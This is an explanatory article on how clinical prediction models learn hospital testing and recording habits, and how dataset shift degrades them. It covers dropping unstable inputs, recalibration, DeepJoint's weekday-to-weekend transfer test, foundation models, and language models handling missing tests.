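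A model with no input for lactate orders can't raise a patient's predicted risk just because a new order set includes a lactate test, but leaving out such inputs makes the model less accurate. Jeanselme and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in 31,692 intensive care patients at the Boston hospital, predicting survival from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. A model that used only each patient's latest results had a C-index (the equivalent of the AUROC for survival times) of 0.720, and adding the number of times staff had done each test raised this to 0.748. For a neural network that processed the whole series of results, adding missing-value flags and the time since the last measurement raised the C-index from 0.727 to 0.744.

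The model can still learn about staff after these inputs are removed. In the bilirubin example, deleting the flag for untested patients leaves the number that developers filled in for them. If that number is the average, say 21 micromoles per litre, nearly everyone with exactly 21 is untested, and a decision tree can single them out. The model also learns how much weight to give real results only from patients whom doctors chose to test, which is why dropping the flag didn't eliminate the overestimates in Groenwold's simulation.

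A model that uses no orders, counts or flags can still pick up the effects of hospital policy from diagnoses. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical specialist hospital that admits only very ill patients. Some are admitted for severe asthma, so those without asthma tend to have worse heart failure. A model trained there would associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission for heart failure. That association would be weaker at a community hospital with looser admission rules.

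Some developers try to subtract an unwanted influence statistically. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, tested this by predicting who smoked among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 others, whose average age sometimes differed from that of the training group. Removing the part of each input that age could explain made predictions worse in every combination they tried. Subtracting the effect of the number of blood tests would probably also make predictions worse, because sicker patients have more tests and the subtraction would remove some of the evidence that they are sick.

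Using a simpler model does not offer protection either. In the same experiment, gradient-boosted trees outperformed a linear model whether or not the participants' age changed.

### Choosing which inputs to drop

Butler and colleagues propose working out in advance which inputs are likely to change. In their 2026 framework, a team first decides what to predict, from which inputs and in which hospitals. It then draws a diagram of what causes what and marks where hospitals or periods differ. Before choosing a method, it checks whether enough stable inputs remain and what the hospital has the resources to maintain.

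One of Butler and colleagues' examples is a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, using a blood marker of Alzheimer's disease and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for its symptoms. One clinic prescribes the drug only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there means severe dementia is probably near, while another clinic prescribes it at the first signs. A model trained at the first clinic would overestimate the risk of patients at the second. The diagram shows the prescription as unstable and the blood marker as stable, so their main recommendation is to drop the prescription.

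They allow exceptions. The developer might keep the drug as an input if a stress test suggests that accuracy would fall only slightly at the new clinic. With data from the new clinic, the developer could also adjust for its prescribing policy by reweighting the training patients. Weights based only on who takes the drug would not be enough, as in the lactate example.

The framework is a way of reasoning, and Butler and colleagues report no experiment showing that teams who use it build better models. They acknowledge that causal diagrams are often wrong or incomplete, and that professional norms and policy targets may be hard to represent in them. The framework is most useful for changes that someone can foresee, such as a planned order set, and would help less with an unannounced software update.

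### Recalibrating and retraining

If a developer keeps the signals, somebody has to correct the model when habits change. The cheapest correction is to change the intercept, the constant in the model's formula. This works perfectly when a change in recording affects every patient equally. In the example of the revised note template, a new heading added one "acute" to every note, and the word had a weight of 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from the intercept *a* cancels the effect:

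log-odds = (*a* − 0.7) + 0.7 × (old count + 1) + … = *a* + 0.7 × old count + …

It works less well when the change affects some patients more than others. After the invented hospital made lactate tests compulsory for pneumonia, its model predicted 132 deaths per 1,000 patients when 48 occurred. Lowering the intercept by 1.23, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.29, corrects the total:

| | Risk with a lactate order | Risk without one | Deaths per 1,000 |
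|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 2% | 132 |
| After changing the intercept | 11.1% | 0.6% | 48 |
| Actual | 9.75% | 1.5% | 48 |

The model now predicts less than half the real risk for untested patients. Adjusting the weight on the order as well would correct the average predicted risk for both tested and untested patients. But no recalibration can distinguish patients tested because a doctor was worried from those tested only because of the protocol, since the model has the same input for both. Retraining could distinguish them only with additional information, such as which orders came from the protocol.

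Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, give an idea of what retraining gains in practice. They trained neural networks on intensive care records from the Boston hospital, with inputs that included which tests and drugs each patient had had. When they predicted sepsis in patients admitted in 2017–2019, a model trained on 2008–2010 had an AUROC 0.090 lower than one trained on 2017–2019. The researchers translated the results into 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, of whom 11 develop sepsis, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%:

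| Years of training data | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Training on newer data helped, but a hospital can't train a model on future records. The study also doesn't show how much of the gap between the older and newer models came from changes in recording, since patients and treatments changed over the same decade. It used the Sepsis-3 definition, which depends on cultures and antibiotics, so part of the gain may come from fitting newer habits in ordering them.

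Sisk and colleagues recommend regularly validating any model that uses measurement patterns, and updating it where necessary. This takes staff and computing time, and Butler and colleagues warn that retraining also carries a privacy risk, because the network may memorise personal information. A hospital that can't commit to this work has good reason to leave out the inputs most likely to change.

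### DeepJoint

Jeanselme and colleagues' DeepJoint models the recording process. It predicts survival and is also trained to predict when staff will next test the patient and which tests they will do.

A recurrent neural network reads the tests in order. At each one, its inputs are the results, flags for which tests staff did, and the time since the previous set. It updates a short list of numbers that summarises the patient so far, and three smaller networks use that list. One estimates the time to the next set of tests, another the chance that it will include each of 21 tests, and the last the patient's risk of death. Training minimises a combined error:

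total error = (1 − α) × survival error + α × (timing error + test-choice error)

The two recording errors are also weighted so that neither dominates. The developers tried α values of 0.1 and 0.3, so survival always counted most. *DeepJoint* (Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version that also predicted the results of the next tests.

The idea behind DeepJoint is that a summary used for several tasks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. Jeanselme and colleagues support this with an existing theorem about networks that predict *M* things at once. If the tasks respond to changes in the input in unrelated ways, the network's sensitivity to a small change shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*, so three tasks would cut it to about 58% of its single-task value. If they all respond identically, there is no reduction. The theorem assumes infinitesimal changes, and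 the researchers acknowledge that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small. They offer it as intuition, so the case for DeepJoint depends on the experiment.

### From weekdays to weekends

The researchers used the weekend as a natural experiment. They trained each model on patients admitted on weekdays and tested it on patients admitted between 8 p.m. on Friday and 8 p.m. on Sunday. For comparison, they trained a second copy on an equal number of weekend patients and tested it on the same patients as the first. They then repeated the test with weekdays and weekends swapped.

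| Model | C-index on weekends, trained on weekdays | C-index on weekends, trained on weekends | Average gap | Average gap in the reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Same inputs, trained only on survival | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Latest results and test counts | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| GRU-D, in which old information fades | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
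| All results, no flags or times | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Hourly averages of results | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Latest results only | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

(The gap is the average size of the difference over 100 random resamplings of the test patients, so it is above zero even when the two scores are equal.)

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the recording process makes models both less accurate and less transferable. Their results support the claim about accuracy better than the one about transferability. The model with test counts lost slightly more performance in the move to weekends than the model with the latest results alone, but it still ranked weekend patients better (0.687 against 0.666). The transferability results are mixed. The network that ignored flags and times had the largest gap in the reverse test, but the model using hourly averages,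 which also ignores the recording process, tied with DeepJoint for the smallest.

The fairest comparison for DeepJoint is with the network that has the same inputs but no extra tasks. On weekend patients, their average gaps were equal, and the differences between the C-indices were far smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.02. In the reverse test, which had many more patients, DeepJoint's gap was clearly smaller (0.004 against 0.013). On a random split of all patients, however, DeepJoint scored 0.739, slightly below the 0.748 of the simple model with test counts. Sisk and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons in which joint models predicted little better than simple summaries.

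The shift was also mild. The average patient had 3.3 glucose tests on weekdays and 2.5 at weekends, and sodium tests hardly differed, whereas the order set in the invented flu example tripled lactate orders overnight. All the patients were in one hospital. Each had all 21 tests at least once, so the study couldn't show what happens when staff stop ordering a test altogether. Recording wasn't the only difference, since 15.2% of weekend patients died, compared with 12.7% of weekday patients. The transfer test measured ranking but not calibration.

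### General methods for resisting shift

Other methods aim to make a model robust without specifying what will change. Many compare records from several years or hospitals and favour patterns that hold in all of them. Guo and colleagues (2022) tested five such methods against ordinary training on 2008–2016 records. Some were slightly better and some slightly worse, but none was substantially more robust. In the sepsis scenario, one of them missed the same 3 cases as ordinary training and raised 28 false alarms instead of 29.

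That method was adversarial training, in which a second network predicts where or when a record comes from, and the main network is trained to make this prediction harder. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, report better results with a version that also penalises inputs whose best weights differ between hospitals. They trained it on three hospital systems and tested it on a fourth, where its AUROC was 0.842, against 0.819 with ordinary training. The share of records whose hospital a simple classifier could identify fell from 72.1% to 39.7%. But the paper doesn't name the hospitals and barely describes their data, so it is weak evidence against the earlier failure.

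The approach can also miss recording habits that all the training hospitals share. If doctors at all three hospitals order lactate at night only when they are worried, the order doesn't help to identify the hospital, so the method may leave it in. The model would then still fail at a hospital that tests everyone.

Training on far more data may help more than special methods. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks to predict the next day's codes in the records of up to 1.8 million Stanford patients. Many of these codes record tests, drugs and procedures, so predicting them also models staff behaviour. The researchers then used each network's summary of a patient as input to a simple prediction model. Five to nine years after the training period, this model's AUROC for admission to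 intensive care had fallen by 3.3%, compared with 8.0% for a model based on counts of codes. For readmission, the pretrained version declined more (7.3% against 4.4%), and its calibration was sometimes worse. Pretraining therefore reduces the need for maintenance in some tasks but does not remove it. Zhang and Li found no such benefit from a different kind of pretraining, which scored 0.812 at their fourth hospital.

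### Large language models

General-purpose language models can fail to use information about which tests are missing, though they might seem safer because they haven't learned one hospital's habits from that hospital's outcomes. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) asked language models to estimate the risk of death for 500 coronary care patients from two days of laboratory tests. Some prompts left out missing tests and others listed them as "Not measured". Without further help, the models did not use the information about which tests were missing, although a simple regression on the same patients improved when given it.

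A model that ignores whether tests are missing won't be misled when the reasons for missing tests change, but it loses the accuracy that this information adds. Models instructed to consider why a test might be missing adjusted their estimates and could predict better. They could also be misled by such a change, like any other model that treats a missing test as reassuring, but a hospital could rewrite the instruction on the day it changed its testing rules, without retraining the model. Including example patients in the prompt also brought the estimates closer to real outcomes, but sometimes made the models overconfident.

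Developers can instead train a language model on what happened to past patients. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) reports that this improved predictions from clinical notes. It also points out that notes contain autofilled, templated and repeated text that may carry little information about the outcome. Training on outcomes rewards a model for using any text that predicts them, including a template heading that doctors choose only when they suspect heart trouble. A model that relies on that heading could still fail if the hospital put it in every note.

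### Whether to use clinicians' judgement

Sisk and colleagues favour using measurement patterns, though they concede that researchers are divided. Missing data can bias a study of what causes a disease, but a prediction only has to be accurate, and a nurse's decision to measure something is information about the patient. The opposing view is that a model should add something clinicians don't already know, and this view underlies the benchmark that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues proposed.

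Both sides can accept the same evidence, because much of their disagreement is about who will use the prediction. Keeping the signals makes sense for planning beds, or for passing on a colleague's concern as CONCERN does, if the hospital tracks how care is recorded and updates the model.

An alert meant to find patients whose illness nobody suspects yet needs different inputs. The patients it most needs to find have worrying vital signs but no orders, and a model that treats a missing test as a sign of low risk lowers their scores. If vital signs alone suggest a 20% risk and the missing test halves the odds, the prediction falls to 11%. Developers of such an alert should leave out orders from the current stay and judge it only on scores from before clinicians act, a test that the original Epic Sepsis Model failed. But removing orders doesn't add information that the other data lack. The Michigan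 researchers' comparison model used no current orders and was still hardly better than chance before treatment.

The case for removal is strongest when a model compares hospitals or sets their payments, because those hospitals control what goes into the record. Test results can replace some diagnosis codes, but only if every hospital follows the same rule for testing patients.
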